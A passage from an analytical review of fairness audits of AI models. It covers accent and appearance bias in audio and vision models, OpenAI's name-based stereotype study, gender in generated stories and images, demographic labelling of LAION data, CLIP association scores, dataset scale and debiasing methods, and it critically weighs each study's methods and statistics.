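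The other 31 questions asked for free-text answers, and an automated judge flagged those that showed bias based on appearance. The share flagged ranged from 1.8% for GPT-5.2 to 21.9% for CogVLM. InternVL3 ranked second on soundness but still had 10.0% flagged. Many of the questions asked what an observer might wrongly conclude from the person's appearance, so these rates would probably be lower in ordinary use.

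### Comparison with the results for names

These results look quite different from those of Vohra and Ravikiran's text experiments, which found almost no effect of names on hiring decisions. Voices and faces might be stronger cues than names, or the results might differ because the studies used different models or tasks.

The text experiments partly support the idea that stronger cues have larger effects. Stating a patient's race changed triage levels in one study, while names had almost no effect in another, and dialect changed judgements of a writer more consistently than names did. But models usually recognise the race that a name suggests, so the cue is not too weak to notice. A face shows race and gender at least as plainly as a name, yet GPT-5.2's parity gap in FairLens was only 0.2 points, so making the group more obvious is not enough to produce a large gap.

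Accent might still be a special case, because it changes the audio the model has to process as well as suggesting where the speaker comes from. A model could rate the content of an answer lower because the speech is unfamiliar or hard to process, much as human interviewers tend to favour standard accents. If so, an accent could lower a score even where changing the name on an otherwise identical page has no effect.

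Results depend on the model. On VIBE's advice task, gender scores ranged from 2.5 to 45.9 across the 12 models. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) gave three speech models the same content in six accents and rated how helpful their answers were. LFM2-Audio's ratings were highest for the Southern British accent and lowest for the Eastern European one, a gap of 0.59 points. For Qwen3-Omni, the gap between the best- and worst-served accents was 0.14. The answers were almost uniformly polite, so any disadvantage lay in the quality of the advice.

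Most of the audio models in VIBE are small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, whereas Vohra and Ravikiran mainly tested large current ones. But the bias is not confined to small models, since Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the second-highest gender score on the advice task (20.2) and the highest accent score (22.5). Some models may also look fair because they make little use of the audio. *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier work in which several audio models kept much of their score on a test after researchers removed the audio.

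The task explains much of the apparent contrast. With the same models and recordings, VIBE's average gender score was seven times as high for advice as for candidate review. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) found nine models fairly robust to demographic factors when they answered spoken multiple-choice questions. A model has less room to use stereotypes when a question has a right answer than when it is asked to guess someone's hobbies.

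The measures also differ. VIBE's score counts any difference in the answers, including ones that leave nobody worse off, while the experiments with names mostly measured whether one group got better ratings. The two can be roughly compared. If the 0.047-point advantage that Vohra and Ravikiran estimated for Black applicants' hiring ratings came from about one applicant in 20 moving from a 3 to a 4, it would equal a VIBE score of nearly 5. VIBE's average scores on candidate review were lower, at 1.9 for gender and 2.3 for accent, so they do not contradict the near-null result for hiring.

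An auditor could separate these explanations by giving one model the same interview answers as audio in several accents, as transcripts with different names, and as transcripts with no name. If a gap appeared only with the audio, the sound of the speech would be the cause. An employer could then remove most of the gap by having the model score transcripts, provided the transcription was equally accurate for every accent.

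## Audits of free-form answers and generated images

Most requests to a chatbot or an image generator have no single right answer, so the auditor has to decide what counts as a difference and which differences matter. A slightly longer cover letter for Ashley than for Brian probably harms neither of them, but career advice that steers Ashley towards lower-paid work could harm her. Some answers are harmful on their own, such as BLIP-2's guesses that people in photographs were thieves, but most differences show up only across many outputs. Models also vary in their answers to the same request, so a difference between two replies may be due to chance.

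### Guessing a library patron's group from the reply

If a model writes to everyone in the same way, nobody should be able to tell from a reply whether it was addressed to a man or a woman. Wang, Clark and Peña (2026) used this idea in *Equitable Intelligence in Practice* to test three small open models that a library could run on its own computers: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Ministral 8B. Each model played a librarian and answered emails from senders with different names. Emails to university libraries asked, for example, how a sports team got its name, while those to public libraries asked for help with tasks such as uploading a résumé. Each model wrote 2,500 replies for each type of library.

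The researchers scored each reply on its use of the 50 most frequent content words, then trained three kinds of classifier to predict the sender's sex or race from those scores. They trained the classifiers on four batches of replies and tested them on a fifth. Chance accuracy is 50% for the two sexes and 16.7% for the six racial and ethnic groups.

Two classifiers could guess the sender's sex at a statistically significant rate only from Llama's replies in the university setting, where they were right 53.6% and 55.8% of the time. The only word that stood out was "Dear", which Llama used with the sender's name to open 66.1% of replies to women and 48.4% of replies to men. The method detects regular differences in vocabulary whether or not they matter, and it can miss a less accurate reply that uses the same common words. Wang, Clark and Peña therefore call it a first screen.

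None of the 18 tests for race was significant, but this is weaker evidence of equal treatment than it seems, because many emails probably gave the models little hint of the sender's race. The researchers chose first names without regard to race and surnames by how common they are in each group, and many Black Americans have surnames such as Williams or Johnson that are also common among white Americans. Gaebler and colleagues checked that their models could identify the race each application suggested, but the library study reports no such check.

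The significance test was also hard to pass. It compared just five accuracy figures, one per batch, and after correction for multiple tests the average margin over chance had to be more than five times its standard error. One classifier guessed race from Ministral's public library replies 3.09 points more often than chance. If the 2,500 guesses were independent, the standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tfrac{1}{6}\times\tfrac{5}{6}}{2500}} \approx 0.75 \text{ points}$$

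The margin is about four times that, which chance would rarely produce even in 18 tests. Ministral may therefore have answered some groups differently. The researchers looked for the words responsible only when a result was significant, so they did not follow this one up.

### Stereotypes in ChatGPT's replies

A language model can compare the meaning of two replies as well as their vocabulary. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to judge replies from six OpenAI models. First-person fairness is fairness towards the person using the chatbot, rather than towards, say, job applicants an employer uses it to rank. ChatGPT can remember a user's name, and at the time it had access to one in about 15% of chats. The OpenAI team collected 1.1 million opening messages from real users, sorted many of them into 66 tasks such as writing a story or debugging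 code, and had the models answer the messages as if they came from users with different names.

Researchers gave GPT-4o pairs of replies to the same message, one written for someone with a woman's name and one for someone with a man's, with the names hidden. They asked it whether giving the first reply to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or neither. When an earlier version of the instructions revealed which reply went to which group, GPT-4o labeled nearly any difference a harmful stereotype, often even after the researchers had swapped the groups.

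One user asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose a model suggests education projects to a share $p_w$ of women and $p_m$ of men, and engineering projects to everyone else. The net stereotype rate is the share of stereotypical pairs minus the share of reversed ones:

$$p_w(1-p_m) - p_m(1-p_w) = p_w - p_m$$

If both shares are 50%, a quarter of the pairs look like a stereotype, a quarter look like the reverse, and the net rate is zero. If the shares are 60% for women and 40% for men, the net rate is 20%. In the real replies, the difference between the two names disappeared when the request asked for "some" projects instead of "5".

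On a random sample of messages, the net gender stereotype rate was below 0.1% for every model except possibly GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest, for which the paper is inconsistent. Rates were highest for open-ended tasks, especially writing a story, where GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. An average over all chats hides this variation because many requests, such as arithmetic, offer little opportunity for stereotyping. Even a rate below 0.1% could affect many people in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

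The team found no significant differences by gender or race in the quality of GPT-4o mini's replies. It also compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards preferred answers, and found that stereotype rates were roughly 3 to 12 times lower afterwards.

### Agreement between GPT-4o and human raters

These rates are only as good as GPT-4o's judgement, so the team had paid workers rate a sample of the same pairs.

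| Groups compared | Correlation between GPT-4o and human ratings | Pairs rated in the same direction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90.3 |
| Asian and white | 0.75 | 68.0 |
| Black and white | 0.67 | 74.0 |
| Hispanic and white | 0.34 | 41.8 |

The gender results are fairly trustworthy, although the check used only 50 pairs. The researchers chose those pairs to span the full range of ratings, which tends to raise the correlation because most ordinary pairs score near zero.

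The racial results are much less certain. Eloundou and colleagues found lower stereotype rates for race than for gender on most tasks, though not on restaurant recommendations, but GPT-4o may have missed racial stereotypes that people would notice. For Hispanic and white names, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B reached a correlation of 0.69, twice GPT-4o's, so the team's conclusion that judges from other companies were not substantially better holds for gender but not for this comparison.

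The audit also used GPT-4o to look for differences that are not necessarily stereotypes. GPT-4o rated the reply to the woman as simpler in language slightly more often than the reply to the man (52.1% to 47.9%). But its simplicity ratings had a correlation of only 0.48 with people's, so users might not notice the difference.

The study covers only English messages. Like other experiments that change only a name, it does not measure the effect of what people ask and how they write.

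OpenAI included a first-person fairness test in its system card for GPT-5.5, and its GPT-5.6 system card describes a version with over 600 prompts. The user gives a name and then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale", and GPT-4o still judges the replies. OpenAI chose prompts that had produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o mini and considers them about ten times as hard as ordinary use, so it divides the result by ten to estimate the everyday rate. If a newer model shows bias on different prompts, this could underestimate its everyday rate. This version compares only men's and women's names, so it doesn't measure racial bias. OpenAI has also tested GPT-5 for political bias using 500 prompts, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*.

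### Female characters in animal stories

A simpler approach is to count who appears in a model's output. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six models continue a story in which a talking animal says "I must go to the river" and then arrives there. They varied the animal, the destination and the randomness setting, and collected 23,800 stories of up to three sentences. Software identified the pronouns that referred to the animal, and its labels closely matched the researchers' own on 200 stories. They compared the results with an earlier survey in which 1,327 people completed nearly the same story.

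| Writer | Neutral or no pronoun (%) | Male (%) | Female (%) | Male share of gendered characters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3 | 11.5 | 3.2 | 78 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9 | 27.9 | 0.2 | 99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0 | 34.3 | 3.8 | 90 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 40.2 | 2.8 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6 | 62.7 | 1.7 | 97 |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0 | 65.2 | 1.8 | 97 |
| People | 46.7 | 39.8 | 13.4 | 75 |

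Only 513 of the models' stories had a female animal, and more than half of those animals were cats. Eight of the 3,400 stories about bears had a female bear.

In stories about a river, the models were about five times less likely than people to write a female character, and 2.8% of their animals were female. Finkley and colleagues report a sixfold difference, but they compare the models' stories about a river, farm, kitchen and store with people's stories about a river alone. In the river stories, the models also wrote a smaller share of male animals than people did (31.6% compared with 39.8%). Neutral wording had replaced about four-fifths of the female characters but only a fifth of the male ones.

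In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Walsh says that developers may be using neutral language to avoid gender bias. The study argues that this makes masculine bias worse, but the differences between models don't clearly support that argument. OLMo 3 was the most neutral model, yet it had the second-highest share of female characters and the smallest male majority among gendered ones. GPT-5.1 was the least neutral and wrote very few female characters. The preference for male characters may therefore be separate from the preference for neutral wording, and removing neutral wording might just produce more male characters.

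The prompt did not mention children, so a product designed for children's stories might behave differently. The survey respondents were readers of the data journalism site The Pudding, who may not write like the general public.

Counting characters also misses what they do. McKenna and Tshuma (2026), in *He's tinkering in his shed while she cries in the kitchen*, gave 112 story prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot. In the stories, men tended to have plans and ambitions, while women tended to be given emotions, relationships and caregiving. This is an opinion article with a small sample, but the stereotype it describes could persist even if half the characters were women.

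### People and places in generated images

Auditors can similarly count people in generated pictures. To test for occupational stereotypes, they might request 100 pictures of a nurse and 100 of a chief executive, then record each person's apparent gender and skin tone. Generated people have no self-reported gender or ancestry, so annotators or software have to judge by appearance.

Errors in that software can distort the count. For example, software with the error rates that Gender Shades found for IBM's service would count only about 33 women in pictures of 50 darker-skinned women and 50 lighter-skinned men, so a balanced set would look two-thirds male.

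Image generators can also stereotype places. *Decomposed evaluations of geographic disparities in text-to-image models* (2024) introduced Decomposed-DIG, a method that scores the object in a generated image separately from its background. One of its measures is coverage, the share of real photographs from a region whose embeddings are close to that of at least one generated image. A generator that draws only one kind of African street would have low coverage of Africa, even if each image were realistic.

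Background coverage was twice as high for Southeast Asia, the best region, as for Africa, the worst, while the best region's object coverage was only 1.2 times the worst's. The generator, a latent diffusion model like Stable Diffusion, had particular trouble producing African backgrounds with buildings and paved streets, or plain indoor scenes. Scoring whole pictures could hide this, because some real photographs had a close match for the whole image and the object but none for the background. Image generators have changed a great deal since 2024, so these ratios are a poor guide to current models, but the method would work equally well on them.

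### Equal shares, real-world shares or the user's request

A count shows bias only in comparison with some standard. Suppose that 88% of nurses in a country are women and that a model draws 88 women in 100 pictures of nurses. The model's share of women matches the workforce but is 38 percentage points above an equal split. If a hospital asks for a poster to attract men into nursing, even an equal split may include too few men.

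The case for equal shares is strongest when no fact determines who should appear. Talking bears, for example, have no real workforce whose gender balance a model could match, and copying the balance in human-written stories would mean about three male characters for every female one. Finkley and colleagues favour a more equal distribution that also includes non-binary and ambiguous characters. Equal shares also avoid repeating an existing imbalance to children who are still learning who can do which job. But they can misrepresent the world, such as when someone wants to illustrate how few women work in a trade.

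Comparing a model's outputs with each group's real-world share suits users who want an accurate picture, and it reveals exaggeration. For example, a model that draws 100 female nurses out of 100 overstates a large real majority. Decomposed-DIG uses a standard of this kind, since it compares generated images with real photographs. Real shares differ by country and decade, as with the share of women among doctors, so auditors must choose which place and period to match. A model that matches real shares also reproduces any discrimination that helped to create them.

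When a request is specific, following it should usually take priority. Someone who asks for a male nurse should get one, and a picture of the signers of the US Declaration of Independence should show only men. But most requests leave gender and race open, and auditors need a standard for those cases. A model could also try to guess what the user would like. In the OpenAI study, stories written for users with women's names were slightly more likely to have a female main character. Some users might welcome that, while others might see it as a stereotype about what women want to read.

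*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) recommends against prescribing a specific fair outcome for a system whose uses are unknown. It proposes disclosing information about the context and testing the system under different designs and inputs, so that people can judge fairness once they know the use. For image generators, an auditor could publish the counts for each prompt and let a textbook publisher and a news site apply different standards, though the developer would still have to choose what the model draws when the prompt is only "a nurse".

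## Biased associations in training data and models, and what carries over into use

When a prompt is only "a nurse", the gender an image generator gives the nurse depends on patterns in the pictures and captions it trained on. Auditors can look for such patterns directly in the training data or in a model's embeddings. Finding them can help a developer learn where a stereotype comes from, but a pattern matters to users only if it carries over into the product.

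### How CLIP places images and texts in one space

CLIP's image encoder and text encoder train together on batches of images and their captions. If a batch has $N$ pairs, and $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between the embeddings of image $i$ and caption $j$, half of the training loss is the average over all images $i$ of

$$-\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{e^{s_{i1}/\tau} + e^{s_{i2}/\tau} + \dots + e^{s_{iN}/\tau}}$$

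where $\tau$ is a scaling factor that CLIP learns. The other half swaps the roles of images and captions. The loss falls when an image moves closer to its own caption and further from the other captions in the batch. After many batches, photographs of dogs lie near the word "dog".

The loss does not depend on why an image and a caption are paired. If captions of photographs of men often contain the word "suspect", the model learns to associate images of men with that word, even if many of the men are police officers or lawyers.

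### The association score

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, measure this pull with a score that many earlier audits also used in some form. For a concept $c$, a set $F$ of images of women and a set $M$ of images of men, it is

$$d(c) = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in F}\cos(x,c) - \text{mean}_{y \in M}\cos(y,c)}{\text{std}_{w \in F \cup M}\cos(w,c)}$$

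Here $\cos$ is the cosine similarity between two embeddings. Suppose the word "nurse" has similarities of 0.32 and 0.24 to two images of women, and 0.26 and 0.18 to two images of men. The means are 0.28 and 0.22, and the standard deviation of all four similarities is 0.05, so the score is 0.06 / 0.05 = 1.2. A positive score means the concept is closer on average to the images of women than to those of men.

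Dividing by the standard deviation makes concepts comparable, but it hides the size of the difference. If all the differences in the example were a tenth as large, the score would still be 1.2. CLIP's labels, however, depend on the raw similarities. Under the scoring formula given earlier, a difference of 0.06 between women and men changes a label's odds against a neutral label by a factor of about 400, and a difference of 0.006 by a factor of only 1.8. Two concepts with the same association score can therefore have very different effects on the labels people get.

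The score also covers only the concepts an auditor thinks to test. *SPELUNKA* (2026) presents a method for finding unexpected associations and giving them meaningful names without first choosing a classification task.

### Labelling 200 million people in LAION-400M

LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million web images with accompanying text. Developers have trained many open CLIP models on it. The collection doesn't record who is in the pictures, so earlier audits examined only parts of it. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024), for example, looked for gender stereotypes about occupations in a subset. Girrbach and colleagues labelled the full portion they had been able to download by 2022, about 91% of the collection.

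The team first ran a program that draws a box around each person it detects, which produced 276.8 million boxes. When a human checked 200 images, the boxes were right in 82.5% of them. They then discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because gender labels become unreliable at that size. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

To label gender, the researchers had three vision–language models judge 3 million boxes and selected 100,000 on which the models mostly agreed. They used these to train a faster classifier, which labelled every box "female", "male", "mixed" or "unclear". For race and ethnicity, they searched the captions for countries and other terms linked to each of seven groups. They then had the same three models label a million images per group and trained a second classifier on the cases where all three agreed.

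The classifiers were 97.2% accurate for gender and 87.4% for race on examples held back from training. Those figures probably overstate their accuracy, because three models had already agreed on most of the examples.

Two people also labelled 648 images, and the researchers compared their answers using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of images on which two labellers agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. For race and ethnicity, the kappa between the two people was 0.654. If all eight possible labels (the seven groups and "unclear") were equally common, that would mean agreement on about 70% of the images. The average kappa between the classifier and the two people was nearly the same, at 0.638. The classifier is thus about as consistent with people as they are with each other, but neither gives a firm answer about someone's race.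 The labels record how people look to others, not how they identify. For gender, the classifier and the people never confused women with men, although they sometimes disagreed about who was unclear.

### Who appears in the data

About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. Girrbach and colleagues think this imbalance explains why CLIP models treat men as the default, as one did in the FHIBE test, but it may not be the whole reason because it is modest. White people make up about 28% of the boxes, four times as many as Black people, the next largest group. More than half of the boxes have no clear race label.

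In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger collection from the same project. They sampled about a million web addresses, of which 46% still worked, and analysed 79,902 faces. White people made up 50% to 60% of the faces, and adults aged 20 to 39 were heavily over-represented. Women appeared more often than expected among younger people, and men among older people.

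The paper's margin of error, about half a percentage point, accounts only for random sampling. Its two face classifiers differed by more than that. One estimated that 57% to 61% of the faces were male, and the other estimated more than 70%. They also disagreed about whether the data contained more Asian or more Middle Eastern people.

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues also report that angry faces were disproportionately male and happy ones female. The link between men and anger was 0.42 on a scale from 0 (no link) to 1 (the strongest possible link). A third program, which is only 66.4% accurate on its own test, classified the expressions. If it tends to mislabel men's neutral faces as angry, some of the link comes from the program rather than the photographs.

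### Crime words in captions

To find out who appears with words about crime, Girrbach and colleagues searched the captions for 63 such words, including "thief", "terrorist", "arrest" and "suspect". For each group, they compared its share of the people in the matching images with its usual share:

$$\Delta_g = \frac{\text{share of group } g \text{ in images with crime words}}{\text{share of group } g \text{ in the whole dataset}} - 1$$

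| Group | Change from usual share (%) |
|---|---|
| Men | +57 |
| Middle Eastern | +206 |
| Black | +51 |
| Southeast Asian | +20 |
| Latino | +19 |
| South Asian | +13 |
| White | −22 |
| East Asian | −22 |

Middle Eastern people appeared with crime words about three times as often as expected, but the captions did not necessarily call them criminals. A news photograph with "terrorist" in its caption might show a victim, a soldier or a politician, and some of the words, such as "battery" and "warrant", often have nothing to do with crime. These distinctions make little difference for CLIP, because its training loss rewards the association either way.

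Errors in the race labels could bias the figures in either direction. Random confusion between groups would make the groups look more alike than they are. But the classifier learned partly from images the team found by searching for country names. If many of those images showed armed conflict, the classifier might be more likely to label people in such scenes Middle Eastern, which would exaggerate the link between that label and crime words.

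Captions of images of men were also more often negative than captions of images of women (33% compared with 21%, excluding neutral captions). But a program that detects hate speech gave higher scores to captions of images of women, and many of the high scores came from sexual content. The program focuses partly on hatred of women, which may account for some of the difference.

### How well the data predict the models' gender bias

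Once every image was labelled, the team tested whether words that mostly accompany women in the data are also more closely associated with women in the models. They drew words from a large list of social roles, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", and a shorter list about appearance, healthcare and other topics, keeping the 2,617 that appeared at least 100 times. For each word, they took the captions whose images showed only women or only men and calculated the share showing women.

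They then calculated each word's association score in CLIP models trained on LAION-400M and fitted a straight line. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in model bias between words that the line explains. For social roles in one CLIP model, $R^2$ was 0.71 when the images used for the score came from LAION-400M, and 0.57 and 0.64 with images from two other sources. Twelve CLIP models showed a similar pattern. The fit was weaker for the shorter list, probably because it contains more general words that often describe things other than people.

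The team requested pictures for each word from two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion until they had 100 that showed exactly one recognisable man or woman, or had tried 500 times. The share of women in the data predicted the share in the generated pictures about as well as it predicted CLIP's scores, with $R^2$ values of 0.64 and 0.63.

Girrbach and colleagues summarise this by saying that the data predict 60% to 70% of the gender bias in these models. This figure is an $R^2$, which measures how well the line predicts differences between words. It does not establish that the data caused that share of the bias, or that the models reproduce the data's gender balance. If a model moved every word equally far towards men, $R^2$ would be unchanged. Something like this seems to happen, since words that accompany women and men about equally in the data tend to lie closer to men in CLIP,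 and many words that mostly accompany women still produce mainly men in Stable Diffusion. Fitting a curve instead of a line raised $R^2$ by only one to three points.

The fit was also poor for crime words, which might worry an auditor most. Nearly all 59 leaned male in both the data and CLIP, but how strongly a word leaned in the data only weakly predicted how strongly it leaned in CLIP. The sample was small, and the words differed less from one another than social roles do.

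### Why the result for race was inconclusive

The same analysis for race and ethnicity gave no clear answer, because too few concepts appeared often enough with people who are not white. Suppose a word has 100 usable captions, and two of the images show Middle Eastern people. The standard error of that 2% share is about 1.4 percentage points, nearly as large as the share itself. For gender, a 50% share based on 100 images has a standard error of 5 points, a tenth of the share. The race labels are also less reliable, which would weaken any correlation further. The result therefore doesn't rule out that racial bias in the data carries over to the models.

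### Correlation and causation

The contrastive loss gives a good reason to expect co-occurrence in the data to cause bias in CLIP, but a correlation can't show how much of the bias it causes. Data from different parts of the web resemble each other and reflect the society that produced them, so a CLIP model trained on a different collection might match LAION-400M's patterns almost as well. The Stable Diffusion result illustrates the problem, since its developers trained it on parts of LAION-5B and the team used LAION-400M as a stand-in for that data.

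A causal test would change the data, retrain the model and measure the difference. *FairDeDup* (2024) did something similar by training CLIP-type models on LAION-400M with and without near-duplicate images. A standard method of removing duplicates strengthened some biases and weakened others. A version that also considered fairness when choosing which images to keep improved the results in nearly all cases. This is stronger evidence that the choice of data affects bias, but it does not isolate the effect of any particular link between a word and a group.

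### Larger datasets

Developers often train on more data to make a model more accurate, and several audits have tested whether this also makes it more biased. Most compare models trained on LAION-400M with models trained on LAION-2B, which has about 2 billion English image–text pairs.

*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), an audit led by Abeba Birhane, examined samples of text from two training datasets, one larger than the other. According to a summary by the Mozilla Foundation, hateful and other harmful content was nearly 12% more common in the larger dataset. A CLIP model's average score for the label "criminal" on photographs of Black men also rose from 0.22 to 0.65 when the model was trained on the larger dataset instead of the smaller one.

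Birhane and colleagues followed this up by testing 14 models on the 597 studio portraits described earlier. The arrows below run from LAION-400M to LAION-2B and show how often each model chose "criminal" from the eight labels.

| Model | Black men (%) | Latino men (%) | White men (%) | Asian men (%) | Gap, Black and white men (points) | Ratio, Black to white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 (150 million parameters) | 89.0 → 49.5 | 84.1 → 38.5 | 62.6 → 26.9 | 41.8 → 9.6 | 26.3 → 22.6 | 1.4 → 1.8 |
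| ViT-B-32 (151 million) | 99.5 → 79.6 | 98.1 → 51.0 | 89.2 → 33.3 | 88.9 → 9.6 | 10.2 → 46.2 | 1.1 → 2.4 |
| ViT-L-14 (428 million) | 12.4 → 77.4 | 1.9 → 71.2 | 8.1 → 61.3 | 0.0 → 28.8 | 4.3 → 16.1 | 1.5 → 1.3 |

The best-known result is the rise for Black and Latino men in the largest model, by 65 and 69 percentage points respectively (the paper writes these as 65% and 69%). In the two smaller models, more data made the label less common for men in every group. But ViT-B-32 became more unequal, because the rate fell by 56 percentage points for white men and only 20 for Black men.

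In the largest model, the rise for Black men is mostly a switch between two offensive labels. Their average score for "criminal" rose by 63 points while their score for "suspicious person" fell by 65, and "human being" hardly changed. "Criminal" is the worse accusation, but the combined score for the two labels stayed about the same. Among white women, the score for "human being" fell by 56 points and the scores for both crime-related labels rose. An audit that combined the two labels would have shown the largest increase among white women.

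Birhane and colleagues warn that a different choice of labels, wording or model could easily reverse the results. They maintain that the harm was hard to avoid even with the most standard choices, which is a fair claim for the largest model but not for the smaller ones. The two collections also differed in filtering as well as size. The project filtered both with an existing CLIP model but lowered the similarity threshold from 0.30 to 0.28 for the larger one, which let in looser matches between images and captions.

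*Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) compared two sizes of CLIP-type model on two sets of photographs. It measured skew, or how much more often a model gave a label to one group than to another. If a model labels 12% of one group and 8% of another as criminal, the skew is 0.5. The abstract states that increasing the training data from 400 million to 2 billion image-text pairs increased bias. In the detailed results, skew rose in six of eight comparisons for crime labels, but in only eight of 16 for warmth and assertiveness labels. Eight of 16 is what one would expect if dataset size made no difference.

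Skew in crime labels also varied with the source of the training data. In most comparisons, models trained on LAION-400M had more gender skew but less racial skew than OpenAI's models, which were trained on the same amount of private data. The paper's abstract reports the opposite for both. The skews are ratios, and the larger LAION models gave crime labels to only 3% of the images in one set, so a small change in one group's labels can shift the ratios a lot.

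Other comparisons don't show a simple effect of size either. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained on more data reproduced people's first impressions of faces more closely, including subtler biases. But *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues, 2025) reports that Berg and colleagues (2022) found the least gender bias in CLIP models with larger training sets. Sarridis and colleagues found that carefully selected datasets improved results by up to 25% over unselected ones of similar size.

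*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* is the broadest comparison, covering 131 CLIP models and 26 datasets. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues found that the choice of dataset and filter predicted bias better than the amount of data or the size of the model. This fits the mixed results for LAION. More data can make a model more or less biased, depending on what the extra data contain.

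### Removing gender or race from the embeddings

A developer who can't retrain a model might try to remove the bias from its embeddings. One method that Al Sahili and colleagues tested, Bias Prompts, adjusts only the text embeddings. If the columns of a matrix $A$ are the embeddings of phrases that name a gender or race, it starts by multiplying each text embedding by

$$P_0 = I - A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top$$

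which removes the part of the embedding that points in those directions. A further step brings pairs such as "male doctor" and "female doctor" closer together.

The results differed between OpenAI's two models. In the smaller model, gender skew in crime labels fell from 1.19 to 0.11, but racial skew rose from 1.81 to 2.95. In the larger model, racial skew fell from 5.28 to 0.98, but gender skew rose from 0.23 to 1.09. Crime labels also became more common in both, rising from 8% to 28% of images in the smaller model and from 13% to 30% in the larger. A method can therefore reduce skew in a harmful label partly by applying the label to more people.

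### Retrieval with unchanged embeddings

Ghate and colleagues tested whether bias in the embeddings predicts bias in use. They studied retrieval, in which a model finds the texts closest to an image or the images closest to a text. Search engines built on CLIP do this without changing the model.

In one experiment, researchers took 1,000 images of Black women, made by blending studio portraits, and calculated how much closer each image lay to 25 very positive words than to 25 very negative ones. For each image, they then had the model retrieve the 500 closest of about 20,000 short sentences, such as "This is the word happy", and averaged how positive people had rated the words in them. They correlated the two measures across the 1,000 images. They ran similar analyses in both directions, for six groups and three models. The average rank correlation over 114 analyses was 0.83.

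A high correlation is partly built into this design, because both measures come from the same embeddings and the 50 words used for the association score come from the same list as the retrieved words. Even in a check unrelated to social groups, the correlation was 0.86. Ghate and colleagues reply that the link is not automatic, because its strength varies. When BLIP-2 retrieved images for phrases naming a group, for example, the correlation was 0.86 for white women but 0.51 for Asian men.

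These correlations also compare items within one group, so they show that images with more negative associations retrieve more negative words, but not that one group fares worse than another. The association scores themselves were most negative for Black women and Black men, and most positive for Asian women.

Ghate and colleagues conclude that larger and more accurate models pass on more bias, but the evidence is limited because it comes mainly from comparing two versions of CLIP.

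### CLIP inside a larger model

Many products connect CLIP to a language model so that it can process images, which requires further training. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) measured bias in 29 CLIP models, chose ten with similar general accuracy, and connected each to the same language model. They kept CLIP and the language model fixed and trained only a small module connecting them, using the same data each time. The finished systems answered questions about photographs and wrote captions.

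When a CLIP model performed better for one group, the finished system did not reliably do the same. Across different measures, tasks and attributes, none of the 28 correlations between the CLIP model's original bias and the finished system's bias was statistically significant. The strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06).

With only ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the study would often miss a moderate link. But if strong links were common, some of the 28 correlations should have been significant, and most were weak.

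Ramos and colleagues suggest that training made the systems converge. The average score for how similarly two models represent the same images rose from 0.940 before training to 0.994 afterward. Their correlations test only whether differences in bias between CLIP models carry over, so they don't justify their inference that CLIP's original bias becomes largely irrelevant. If all ten CLIP models treated men as the default and all ten finished systems did the same, the correlation could still be zero. The shared bias could have come from CLIP, from the language model or from the data that trained the connecting module.

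The study also found that a CLIP model's bias depends heavily on the test images. The researchers sorted photographs into clusters, such as sports and music, and measured bias in each. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest gender bias on pictures with guitars. Some clusters may have had little more than 100 images, so part of this variation is probably noise. But the variation is another reason why one overall bias score might not predict how biased a model will be in a particular use.

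### Why the studies differ

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Ghate and colleagues measured bias and its effects in the same embeddings, while Ramos and colleagues put a trained module and a language model in between. Ghate and colleagues also compared images within a model to see which attract negative words, whereas Ramos and colleagues compared ten models to see which leads to the most biased system. Bias could therefore carry over strongly by the first test and not at all by the second.

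Older work on language models had already found only a weak link between a model's bias before further training and its bias afterwards. According to Ghate and colleagues, Cao and colleagues (2022) found little correlation between bias measured inside language models and bias measured in later tasks. Steed and colleagues (2022) found that reducing a model's bias before fine-tuning did little to reduce discriminatory results afterwards. Cabello and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion for models that combine images and text.

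However, bias from pretraining does not always disappear. Feng and colleagues (2023) found that political leanings language models picked up from their training text affected later tasks. Steed and colleagues found a strong link between bias in the fine-tuning data and bias in the results, but Ramos and colleagues point out that changing those data made a difference only for models without pretraining. Pretraining therefore seems to have some influence that the usual bias scores don't capture.

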